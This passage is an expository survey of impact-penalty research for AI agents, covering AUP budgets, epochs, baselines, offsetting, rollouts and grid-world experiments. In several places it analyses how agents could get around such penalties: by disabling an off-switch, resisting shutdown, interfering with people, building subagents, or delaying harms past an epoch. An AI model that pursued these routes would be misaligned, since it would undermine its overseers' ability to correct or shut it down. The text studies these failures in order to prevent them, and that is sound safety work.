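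The agent's past achievements still count towards its own goal, but they add the same amount to the value of acting and of stopping, so they don't affect the choice. Past penalties do affect it, because they apply only if the agent acts. A robot that has used half its budget to achieve something valuable has as much left as one that wasted the same amount on a broken button.

This defence conflicts with Turner's remark to Shah that, all else equal, an agent's starting time is not generally a concern. With a budget, the starting time matters a great deal. Suppose two identical robots face identical buttons, and both are sure that the next press will work. One has already failed four times and the other has just been switched on. The first only breaks even by pressing, while the second expects to gain 0.4. Wiping the first robot's memory and restarting it would restore its budget.

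The budget also gives the agent the kind of objective Shah had in mind. "No more than N units of impact" depends on what the agent has already done, just as "exactly five jumping jacks, ever" does. "Only the future counts" is therefore not a general principle of the 2018 proposal. Measuring ability from the present and keeping a running total need separate justifications. The running total is justified because designers want to limit what the agent does overall.

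### Does the agent keep to its plans?

Turner also claimed that the agent is dynamically consistent, meaning it expects to evaluate a plan later the same way it does now. An agent without this property may have a reason to restrict its own later choices. According to his Theorem 4, the expected score of any plan is the same whether the agent calculates it at the start or partway through. As the agent completes steps, their penalties move from the sum for the rest of the plan into PastImpacts, so the total stays the same.

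The theorem assumes that the unit of impact stays constant and that the agent starts with no past penalties. The proof also relies on the agent not expecting its model to change in any particular direction. Turner argued informally that recalculating the unit at every step should do no harm, because the agent scales each future penalty by the unit it expects to apply at that step.

The proof has a more serious gap. It uses the formula for plans that contain an action at both times. But once an agent has taken the last action in a plan, the rest of the plan is inaction, and the past penalties no longer apply to it. Suppose the robot's goal gives 0.5 for delivering the parcel and another 0.2 for ringing the handbell. The scaled penalties are 0.3 for the delivery and 0.05 for the bell.

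| Plan | Score at the start | Score after the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel, then ring the bell | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Deliver the parcel, then do nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 |

At the start, the robot prefers to do both jobs. After the delivery it prefers to stop, although nothing unexpected has happened. The first row satisfies the theorem but the second doesn't. The order of the jobs also matters. If the robot rings the bell first, it then has 0.5 to gain from the delivery against total penalties of 0.35, so it does both.

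The exemption for inaction causes this reversal, but it also makes the limit work. If past penalties applied to every plan, including inaction, the theorem would have no exceptions, but the robot would keep pressing the broken button. A fixed cap would avoid both problems. The designer could subtract past penalties from every plan and also give a very low score to any history in which those penalties exceed the budget. The robot would then do both jobs in either order and stop pressing the broken button after ten presses, when its penalties reached 1.

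### Resetting the total

Turner divides the agent's existence into long periods called epochs, with 100 years as his example, and resets the running total, PastImpacts, to zero at the start of each. The agent plans only as far as the end of the current epoch. A robot that had stopped pressing the broken button would start again in the next epoch if its model still predicted success. The budget therefore limits impact per epoch, so an agent that runs for ten epochs can use it ten times.

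Turner argued that the reset doesn't make the agent inconsistent, because the agent never considers actions beyond the end of the epoch. It therefore won't save a project until its budget is renewed. But this avoids the conflict only by keeping the agent from looking ahead. The designers do have to consider later epochs, since they care about the combined impact.

Turner listed other problems with epochs. Near the end of an epoch, the long-term penalty captures less of an action's impact because little time is left for the impact to appear, so an agent might put off harmful actions until then. An agent might also set up a mechanism that delays the impact until after the epoch, which he called impact shunting. He hoped that intent verification, the rule that every step must help the agent's own goal, would exclude such schemes.

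An infinite epoch would remove the boundary, but Turner thought it would probably reduce the long-term effect of making one paperclip to zero. The unit of impact would then be zero, and the agent would do nothing. He also considered having the agent always plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The period over which it judges its plans would then move forward at every step, which seemed to him dynamically inconsistent.

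The length of the epoch also affects how large the budget has to be. Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day for 100 years, each delivery has a penalty of one unit, and all 36,500 deliveries contribute equally to its goal. If N is 36,500, the total penalty for the deliveries would equal the utility gained from them, so the robot would have no reason to start. If N is 365,000, it would work for 90 years and then stop, because the remaining 0.1 of utility would only equal the total penalty. A budget of that size would also allow a single action with an impact of 100,000 units, provided the robot had enough to gain from it. Shorter epochs would allow a smaller budget, but it would be renewed more often.

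### A price without a limit

The 2019 version has no budget, running total or epochs. At each step, Turner and colleagues multiply the scaled penalty by λ and subtract the result from that step's reward.

Turner had complained that u′ "never really applies penalties" and only uses them to grade plans. In the 2019 version, the agent does receive each penalty as it goes along. But an old penalty still doesn't affect later choices, because it is the same whether the agent now acts or stops. If each press carries a scaled penalty of 0.1 and the robot is sure that the next one will earn 0.5, pressing is worth 0.4 however many times it has failed, so the broken button is a problem again.

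Learning can help with this case, because an agent that tries a broken button often enough in training will learn that pressing it earns nothing. But learning doesn't limit the total penalty when the agent's model is accurate. Suppose the button works 30% of the time and can give its reward repeatedly. Each press then earns 0.15 on average and adds a penalty of 0.1, so the agent has a good reason to press forever, and its total penalty has no upper limit. Discounting keeps the agent's score finite but doesn't reduce the number of presses.

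In the 2019 version, λ therefore sets how heavily each action's impact is penalised, whereas N limits the total. A high λ can stop the agent from taking a single action with a large impact, but it allows any number of small-impact actions that each earn more reward than the penalty takes away. Turner and colleagues suggest starting cautiously and lowering λ until the agent does its job effectively, much as Turner had planned to start cautiously and raise N. They also loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the reward function might be wrong.

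For a job that never ends, a penalty may be more practical than a limit on total impact, since the robot delivering parcels would not have to stop on reaching the limit. The new reward function also defines an ordinary decision problem based on states and actions, so the agent has no reason to abandon a plan just because it has completed part of it. The experiments couldn't show how much impact might accumulate over a long period, because each episode lasted at most 20 steps.

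A designer could restore the limit by adding the total of past penalties to the state, like the counter for jumping jacks, and making the reward depend on that total. Without such a record, the state is the same after every failed press, so the robot can't follow a rule such as "stop after five".

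## What the present is compared with

A running total is one way to penalise an agent for its earlier actions, and the choice of baseline is another. Every impact penalty compares the agent's situation with some alternative, the baseline, and with some baselines the agent is penalised for an old action again at every step.

### Three baselines

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* distinguishes three baselines, or states with which the present can be compared. Here s_t is the state at time t, and I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step.

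| Baseline | State used for comparison at time t |
|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀, the world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | I applied t times to s₀, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | I(s_{t−1}), the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the last step only |

Suppose the gymnasium robot runs for 20 steps and breaks its legs on the first. After each step, the penalty is 0.1 times the difference between the number of jumping jacks the robot could do in the next five steps and the number it could do in the baseline. In the starting-state and inaction baselines, the robot always has working legs, so the penalty is 0.5 at every step, or 10 in total. In the stepwise baseline, the robot's legs are also broken from the second step onward, so the penalty is 0.5 at the first step and zero afterwards.

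The starting state and the inaction baseline differ when something other than the robot changes the world. Suppose ringing the handbell is also an auxiliary goal, and a caretaker takes the bell home at step ten. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised for the missing bell from then on, so it has a reason to hide the bell from the caretaker. Researchers call this interference. The inaction baseline avoids it, because the caretaker would have taken the bell even if the robot had done nothing.

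Turner and colleagues treat each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit the designers' real goal. The starting state is a sensible baseline if people had already arranged things well when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way then would arrange things well. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as workers in a factory would.

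The world without the agent is also hard to know. Naiff and Goel note that it requires reasoning about a past that didn't happen, whereas the stepwise baseline requires only a prediction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that "never switched on" and "switched on but idle" are different worlds, since an idle machine can still affect its surroundings. They also warn that in chaotic environments almost any action leads to a different course of events. A penalty that doesn't distinguish these differences from real damage will either stop the agent from acting or be too weak to protect anything. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances that the agent didn't cause, instead of two particular courses of events.

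### Rewards already earned no longer cancel

Past rewards for an additive goal no longer cancel if the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, because the two sides then have different pasts. Let G be the reward earned so far and F the from-now value, and let G′ and F′ be the same quantities in the baseline world. The difference between the whole-history values is then

$$W - W' = (G - G') + (F - F').$$

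Suppose the robot has done five jumping jacks, worth 0.1 each, and could do five more in the next five steps. A robot that had never acted could also do five in that time. The whole-history value is 1.0 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second, so the penalty is 0.5. The from-now value is 0.5 for both, so the penalty is 0. If the first robot now stands still, the whole-history value gives a penalty of 0.5 at every later step, for work it has finished and can't undo.

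The robot can remove this penalty by breaking its legs, which lowers its whole-history value to 0.5, the same as in the baseline world. A penalty that the robot could not change would at least not affect its choices, but this one gives it a reason to harm itself. It would also give Turner's jumper, who has done many jumping jacks, a good reason to cripple himself afterwards, as he does in the example.

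| What the robot has done | Later penalties, from-now value | Later penalties, whole-history value |
|---|---|---|
| Five jumping jacks | 0 | 0.5 per step |
| Five jumping jacks, then the leap | 0.5 per step | 0 |

These figures apply to both the starting state and the inaction baseline, since nothing else in the gymnasium changes. Penalising only losses doesn't help much. The robot would not be penalised for its jumping jacks, but they would give it a credit of 0.5, which it could use to break its legs without penalty.

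The stepwise baseline avoids this because the two worlds it compares differ only in the last step. If the values are measured after the action, each jumping jack changes the whole-history value by 0.1 once, and the penalty for the leap is 0.5 whichever value is used.

History-dependent goals can also give strange results with the inaction baseline. Suppose the robot exists for only ten steps, the goal is "exactly five, ever", and the robot does five jumping jacks in the first five steps. At that point an idle robot could still do five, so both whole-history values are 1. One step later the idle robot has only four steps left, so its value falls to 0, while the real robot's value is still 1. The real robot now gets a penalty of 1 because it has met the goal and the idle robot no longer can. If it had done a sixth jumping jack in that step, its value would also be 0 and it would get no penalty.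 The from-now values are 0 in both worlds, because four steps are too few for five jumping jacks.

These results don't refute Shah's argument for giving credit, because it concerned a penalty that compares acting with doing nothing. But they mean that a designer who uses whole-history values should avoid comparing the agent with one that never acted.

### Undoing a finished job

From-now values remove the penalty for past work only if that work did not change the present state. Five jumping jacks leave the gymnasium unchanged, but many jobs are worth doing because they change the world.

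The standard example is a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off the belt, which earns a reward. The baseline is the world where the agent never acted, and there the vase is broken. The rescued vase therefore differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. This is offsetting, which means undoing an earlier effect only to lower the penalty.

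Suppose the reward is 50 and the penalty for an intact vase is 1 per step for the last 15 steps. The agent then scores 35 if it keeps the vase safe and nearly 50 if it puts the vase back and lets it break. A stronger penalty widens the gap until rescuing the vase is no longer worthwhile.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the rescue once, at the step when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

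In another of Filan's examples, an agent has to paint a car pink. The owner will see the car and post about it online, which changes many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. An agent trying to match the world in which it never acted would have a reason to trick the owner into not noticing the new colour.

### Effects that come later

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness. Suppose the robot puts a safe vase onto the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action the vase is still intact, so a simple comparison of its condition shows no damage. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step. The damage is then part of the baseline, so the robot is never penalised for it.

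The off-switch example of Turner and colleagues shows how large the error can be. If the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), while waiting one step first has a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 for any γ, but the difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default γ of 0.996.

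The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing for some time. The agent makes one rollout from the state after its action and another from the stepwise baseline, and the penalty compares later states in the two rollouts. For the robot that puts the vase on the belt, the first rollout ends with a broken vase and the second with an intact one.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* instead averages over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. If V is the state value for an auxiliary goal and s_k is the state after k steps of inaction, the rollout value is

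$$RV = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V(s_k).$$

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is intact, even on the belt, where the robot could still save it, and 0 once it has broken. With γ at 0.9, the rollout with the safe vase has a value of 1, and the rollout in which the vase breaks after two steps has a value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The robot's penalty for putting the vase on the belt is therefore 0.81.

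### What the grid worlds showed

Two groups tested these baselines in small grid worlds. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, from DeepMind, combined the three baselines with several ways of measuring the difference from them, including attainable utility, relative reachability and the simplest, unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Each agent learned over 10,000 attempts and explored less and less until attempt 9,000. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of safe and successful behaviour. They repeated each test 20 times and scaled the scores so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour.

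Besides the vase, they tested for interference using a dish of sushi that travels along a belt towards a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as baseline, agents with the attainable utility or relative reachability penalty took the sushi away and scored 0. The unreachability penalty didn't cause this, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

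In the vase test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the inaction baseline made a mostly harmless agent worse. Every version that penalised both gains and losses relative to this baseline put the vase back, but some that penalised only losses did not. If the measure does not depend on how long things take, lifting the vase is fully reversible and incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. Every version with the stepwise baseline left the vase safe.

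Turner and colleagues ran similar tests with planning agents that had perfect models of the world. They used the default penalty strength of 0.67 and changed one feature of the penalty at a time. Their hidden score gave 1 for finishing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect. Their interference test used a pallet on its way to a person. The results below are for attainable utility penalties that count both gains and losses.

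| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone (DeepMind) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the pallet alone (Turner and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the rescued vase safe (both groups) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leave the off-switch alone (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Leave the off-switch alone (Turner and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |

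The two groups disagree about what the agent does with the off-switch when the starting state is the baseline. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues found that their agent left the switch alone only at strengths above 1, and the DeepMind researchers were free to choose a much higher value.

These failures are good evidence against the starting state and inaction baselines, especially in the DeepMind tests, where the agent interfered or offset even at the most favourable penalty strength. The stepwise baseline's successes are weaker evidence, because real designers can't tune a penalty against a hidden score of everything they care about, and each world contained only one opportunity for a known kind of mistake.

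Neither group compared from-now values with whole-history values. Their auxiliary goals gave rewards for states, and the agents measured what they could achieve from their present state, so all the results are for from-now values. For such goals, the choice would have made little difference with the stepwise baseline, where the rewards already earned cancel, but it could have made a large one with the inaction baseline, where they don't. To test this, the researchers would only have to add the auxiliary rewards earned so far to each side of the comparison.

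### When undoing is the right thing to do

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including those that designers would want. Filan describes a system that has built most of a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start running, and it will release dangerous radiation unless the system adds safety features, which it obviously should. But with the stepwise baseline, the radiation is what happens if the system does nothing, so preventing it counts as an impact.

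Filan is concerned that the penalty depends too much on the order in which the agent does the work. Let r be the penalty for a release of radiation, and suppose the agent uses rollouts. If it builds the reactor first, it incurs a penalty of r for the predicted release and then another r for preventing it. If it installs the safety features first, it incurs neither penalty. An agent that foresaw the danger would therefore install the safety features first, but an agent that discovers the danger only after building the reactor has a reason not to add them.

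Victoria Krakovna, who led the DeepMind experiments, came to a similar view in 2020. In one of her examples, a self-driving car accelerates on a straight road, after which doing nothing will take it through a red light and into a pedestrian. A rollout penalises the car for this when it accelerates, but that penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes. At the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so braking would probably add a further penalty. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because the pedestrian is unharmed in a world where the car never moved.

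She proposed returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent receives a reward at every step while the vase is intact, and not just once for lifting it, it will keep the vase safe as long as this reward is larger than the penalty. For tasks that reward the agent only once, she suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives its reward, so that it would be compared with an agent that had done the job and stopped. Earlier rewards would also cancel again, because the two worlds would share their past up to that moment.

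Lindner and colleagues agree that some offsetting is desirable but raise three objections to rewarding the agent at every step after it completes the task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task completed. Many tasks have no moment of completion, and the agent earns rewards throughout. And an agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. The last objection is the most awkward for AUP, which penalises gains as well as losses largely to make agents accept shutdown.

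They suggest distinguishing what the agent does to complete its task from what follows from completing it. If a robot opens the front door to go shopping, the open door is only a means, and the robot should close it before the wind knocks over a vase in the hall. The survival of the vase on the conveyor belt is a consequence of the completed task, so the agent should not undo it. A designer with a diagram of causes and effects could forbid the agent to interfere with anything that the goal state causes and let it undo everything else.

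This rule gives the right answer for the door, the vase and the pink car, but not obviously for the power plant. If the goal state is a running plant, the radiation is one of its consequences, and the rule would forbid the agent from preventing it. To avoid this, the designer would have to define the goal as a plant that runs safely, which requires knowing about the danger in advance. Lindner and colleagues regard tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem.

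Naiff and Goel consider how much time has passed. An agent could choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and compare it with doing nothing for as long. It would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but no reason to reverse anything from before the plan began. They think even unwanted offsetting may do little harm over a short period, but is much riskier over a long one because people may have made decisions that rely on the change. If a robot put up a shelf last year and people have filled it with books, taking the shelf down would be a new disturbance.

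They also describe a penalty that Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022, which charges for increases in distance from the baseline and gives refunds for decreases. If d_t is the distance at time t, the penalty for one step is γd_{t+1} − d_t. When these are added up with discounting over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t\big)=\gamma^T d_T-d_0.$$

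The total penalty depends only on the world's final distance from the baseline and its initial distance, which is normally 0. The agent isn't penalised repeatedly for one old action, and closing the door cancels the penalty for opening it. But putting the vase back on the belt also cancels the penalty for removing it if the baseline is a world without the agent, and a harm that has vanished by the last step adds nothing to the total.

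### When doing nothing does harm

Doing nothing can be a harmful default, as with the robot that stops while carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. The inaction baseline can have the same problem if the agent took over a car that was already moving. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of a car on a winding road, where the default is always a crash. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

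A better default would be to follow the road, but somebody has to define a default for each task. Rollouts have a similar fault. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps, after which the rollout assumes it does nothing to prepare for landing. They would rather predict what the agent would really do next. That would be more realistic, but the penalty would then depend on the behaviour it is supposed to influence.

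The default matters most when somebody is already in danger. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a grid world based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. Their agent receives a reward for reaching a goal square and a small penalty for every step. Another penalty compares each action with doing nothing, using randomly generated auxiliary rewards and counting only losses. They chose the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly.

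The penalty worked well when nobody was in the vats, and in the simplest world the share of vats left unbroken rose from about 4% to over 99%. But when there was a person inside, the agent rescued them in only 0.3% of attempts, because leaving the vat alone incurred no penalty. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for actions that improve the other person's prospects, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. They did not try other baselines, so their results don't show whether another one would have done better. That seems unlikely, since the person is trapped at the start and would still be trapped if the agent had never acted.

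### Does a moving baseline make the agent inconsistent?

AUP agents sometimes gain by restricting their own later choices, like the robot that disables its ability to turn towards a red button. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, argues that the stepwise baseline isn't the cause. If a penalty depends only on the present state and the previous one, it is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no reason to restrict its later choices, even though the baseline changes after every action.

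The inconsistency comes from measuring what the agent is able to do. Attainable utility depends on which actions the agent could take, so the agent can lower its penalty by removing some of those actions. Using the starting state or inaction as the baseline doesn't prevent this, because the penalty still depends on the agent's present abilities.

Armstrong adds the qualification that the robot's removal of the action "go south" can also be described as entering a state in which "go south" has no effect. Under that description, the set of actions is unchanged and the agent is technically consistent, but it behaves exactly as before. The agent's consistency is therefore little reassurance if it can still put itself into such a state.

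The baseline matters more when the agent builds a subagent. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent defeats every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, even one that tracks features of the world instead of the agent's abilities. With the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to a measure that tracks features of the world. That baseline compares the present with a world without the agent, which also has no subagent, so whatever the subagent changes still counts.

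## How later measures of ability treat the past

Since 2018, researchers who measure ability have mostly attached rewards to states, so they have seldom had to decide whether past achievements, such as a robot's five jumping jacks, still count. But they have had to decide whether a goal the agent is achieving now counts towards what it can achieve.

### Learning about a past loss

In posts from 2019 and 2020, Turner wrote that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want.

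Suppose a thief empties a woman's bank account on Monday and she finds out on Friday. Her ability to buy things fell on Monday, but her estimate of it didn't fall until Friday. Turner's example of the driver who hasn't yet noticed the cliff also concerns such an estimate. Learning of the loss on Friday is an impact if impact means a change in her estimate, but not if it means a change in her real ability. On both readings, the theft matters because it limits what she can do from now on.

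Some news about the past doesn't limit what a person can do. Suppose a man wanted his father to read a letter before dying, and now learns that it never arrived. He can do as much as he could before, but he has got less of what he wanted. His from-now value is the same and his whole-history value has fallen, so the phrase "the ability to get what one wants" doesn't settle the dispute between Shah and Turner.

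This can happen even with an additive goal. Past rewards cancel when we compare two actions with the same past, but not when we compare an agent's beliefs before and after it learns something. If the robot thinks it has done five jumping jacks, worth 0.1 each, and then discovers that it did only three, its whole-history value falls by 0.2 and its from-now value doesn't change. An impact penalty would not discourage the robot from checking, though, because before it looks, the average of what it might find equals what it already expects.

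### Goals the agent is achieving now

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Shah is one of the co-authors. Their measure, written POWER, uses a probability distribution D over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

They subtract R(s), the reward for being in the present state, because the agent can no longer control being there. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step, starting from the next step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

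Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The subtraction matters when an agent is using something up. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 while a match is lit, and the robot's only match might burn for one step. With γ at 0.9, the state value rises from 0.9 to 1 when the robot lights the match, but the goal's contribution to POWER falls from 0.1 to 0 because the robot can get no more reward after that step.

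POWER leaves out everything before the present, so it is the same for two robots in the same state, however they got there. If past rewards counted, the two could have different amounts of power even though they could do exactly the same things. That is a good reason to leave the past out of a measure of power, but the past may still matter to some goals.

Relative reachability treats the present state differently. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of state y from state x as

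$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. An agent that is already in y needs no steps, so y has a reachability of 1. A state that the agent has visited and left counts only if the agent can get back to it.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. A robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete a future task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. The new task starts from the state in which the agent has left the world, so earlier events can't complete it. If the agent is already in the chosen state, the task has its full value of 1.

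They illustrate this with two states, where the agent can stay in the first or move irreversibly to the second. With γ at 0.9 and both states equally likely to be the future task, staying has an average value of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. After moving, the average is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, because the agent gets no credit for having been in the first state.

The table shows how much one goal, "be in state y", contributes to each measure when γ is 0.9.

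| Situation | State value | POWER | Reachability or future task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was in y and can't return | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent is in y but must leave for good at the next step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent is in y and can stay forever | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In a second version of the future-task reward, a present achievement can lose its value. An imaginary reference agent does nothing during the current task and then pursues the same future task as the real agent. The future task counts as complete only when both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent has already reached it and the reference agent needs two steps, the task is worth 0.81. If the reference agent can never reach it, the task is worth nothing. Krakovna and colleagues added this condition to prevent interference, such as taking away somebody's sushi, and it prevented interference in their grid worlds.

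These measures use only simple goals, on the expectation that complex tasks can often be broken down into them. For example, an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. The task "do exactly five jumping jacks, ever" can't be broken down this way unless the state includes a count of the jumping jacks done so far.

### A goal revealed late

Future tasks begin after the current one, so it makes sense to score them without counting what came before. But a designer may learn only halfway through what the agent should have been doing from the start. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this situation.

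A human knows the true reward function, while an assistant knows only the distribution D from which it is drawn. The human reveals the function at a random step t, which doesn't depend on what the assistant does. Until then, the assistant can't learn anything more about it. One example is a driver who has no passenger yet and waits where he can quickly pick up a range of likely customers. Another is a restaurant that prepares for many possible orders before the first customer arrives.

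After the reveal, the assistant should simply follow the best policy for the true reward. The difficult part is how to act beforehand. The model scores the assistant on the true reward at every step, including the steps before the reveal. Let R̄(s) be the average reward for state s over all the possible reward functions, and V_D(s) the average state value. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^t\,V_D(s_t)\big].$$

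The first part covers the time before the reveal and uses the average reward R̄, because the assistant can't adapt its early behaviour to a goal it doesn't know. The second part is what the assistant can achieve from the reveal onward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli then rewrite the second part using POWER. POWER leaves out the present reward, so the reward at the moment of the reveal moves into the first part.

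This gives Turner's convention a firmer basis than his picture of aliens did. The assistant should preserve its ability as measured from the reveal, because that is when it will start to use that ability on purpose. If the reveal has the same chance p of coming at every step, any step could be the one, so the assistant always has a reason to care about its ability from the present. It also doesn't need to keep track of how long it has waited, because the expected remaining wait is always the same. The best early policy is the one that maximises the reward

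$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,V_D(s)$$

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The sooner the assistant expects to learn the true goal, the more weight it gives to ability.

The past still counts in this model, and the assistant can ignore it when deciding what to do only in special cases, such as when every state has the same average reward. Every early course of action then looks equally good in advance, so the assistant only has to consider its ability at the reveal. Afterwards, the designers may still find that the early steps went well or badly by the true goal.

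### What the model leaves unexplained about AUP

The best early policy also maximises a reward that looks much like AUP's. If s_i is the assistant's state at step i and s_i^∅ the state it would be in if it had done nothing, that reward is

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V_R(s_i^{\varnothing})-V_R(s_i)\big].$$

The factor p/(1 − p) serves as λ, where p is the chance of a reveal at each step. It is about 0.11 when p is 10% and 1 when p is 50%.

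However, this formula doesn't take an absolute value, so the assistant does better by gaining ability. AUP penalises gains, largely so that an agent will not resist shutdown. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli leave that danger out of their model by assuming that the assistant can't influence when the human reveals the goal, though they acknowledge that a real agent might keep its designers from correcting it. They have not derived AUP as a solution to their model, and they call the choice of baseline and of which changes to penalise "more of an art than a science".

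The researchers tested whether AUP agents would score well by the model's standard. They used the earlier grid world with the crate and another with a person the agent could bump into. The agents trained without seeing the true goal, which the researchers revealed at step ten. The score was the reward up to then plus the most reward still possible afterwards.

In one test, the true goal, revealed after ten steps, gave 1 for being at the target and −2 for causing the side effect. The AUP agent beat an ordinary agent by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other. For scale, a loss of 2 at every step forever adds up to 500 at the test's discount factor of 0.996. When the signs were reversed, so that the side effect became desirable, the AUP agent scored only 2 and 20 points less than the ordinary agent. It missed some reward in the first ten steps by not causing the side effect, but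 it could still cause it after the goal was revealed. A score that started at that point would have left out the missed rewards.

The results for 1,000 random goals were weaker than those for the side effects AUP was designed to prevent. The AUP agent did better on 78% of the goals in the crate world but on only 49% in the world with the person, where the median difference was slightly negative. The researchers didn't know why the results differed between the two worlds.

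### When the revealed goal also judges what came before

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli use rewards that depend only on the state, so the score splits neatly at the reveal. A history-dependent goal u need not split. Let h be the history up to the reveal and W_u(h) the highest expected utility that the whole history can still have, given h. Before the reveal, the assistant should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,h}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}\big[W_u(h)\big],$$

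which is an average of whole-history values.

Suppose the gymnasium robot has ten steps and its designers reveal its goal after the fifth. The goal is to do exactly N jumping jacks over all ten steps, where N is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 5. The table gives the robot's chance of being able to meet this goal and, for comparison, its chance if N applied only to the last five steps.

| What the robot did before the reveal | N counts only the last five steps | N counts all ten steps |
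|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One jumping jack | 1 | 0.83 |
| Three jumping jacks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five jumping jacks | 1 | 0.17 |
| Broke its legs without jumping | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If the goal covers all ten steps, five jumping jacks do as much harm as breaking the robot's legs, because both leave it able to satisfy only one of the six possible requests. An agent that preserved its ability from the reveal onward would protect its legs but would have no reason to stop jumping.

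The result depends on what the designers might want. If N were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, a robot with working legs could satisfy six of the eleven requests. The jumping jacks it had done in the first five steps would only change which six.

The model therefore doesn't support a general rule of ignoring the past. Designers who reveal a goal late may want something that depends on what has already happened, and the agent should then preserve its ability to achieve that goal given its past. The 2022 model could handle this case if a counter were added to the state, because V_D would then depend on the count.

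### Turner's reservations in 2022

By this time Turner had a more basic doubt about the approach. AUP assumes that a designer can give an agent a goal by writing a reward function. In a footnote, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that this way of describing reward can mislead, citing Turner's argument, also from 2022, that rewards are better understood as reinforcing whatever computations led to reward during training. Training a network with a penalty for impact might therefore not give it the goal of having a low impact.

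An appendix to the paper applies this to advanced AI. A formula for a desirable motive doesn't show how to produce that motive in a trained system. The three researchers thought most of the work towards a low-impact superintelligent AI begins with understanding how AI systems generalise from their training, and described their paper as a very small contribution. Their doubt applies equally to from-now and whole-history values, because either would enter training through the same reward.

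### Overseers instead of abilities

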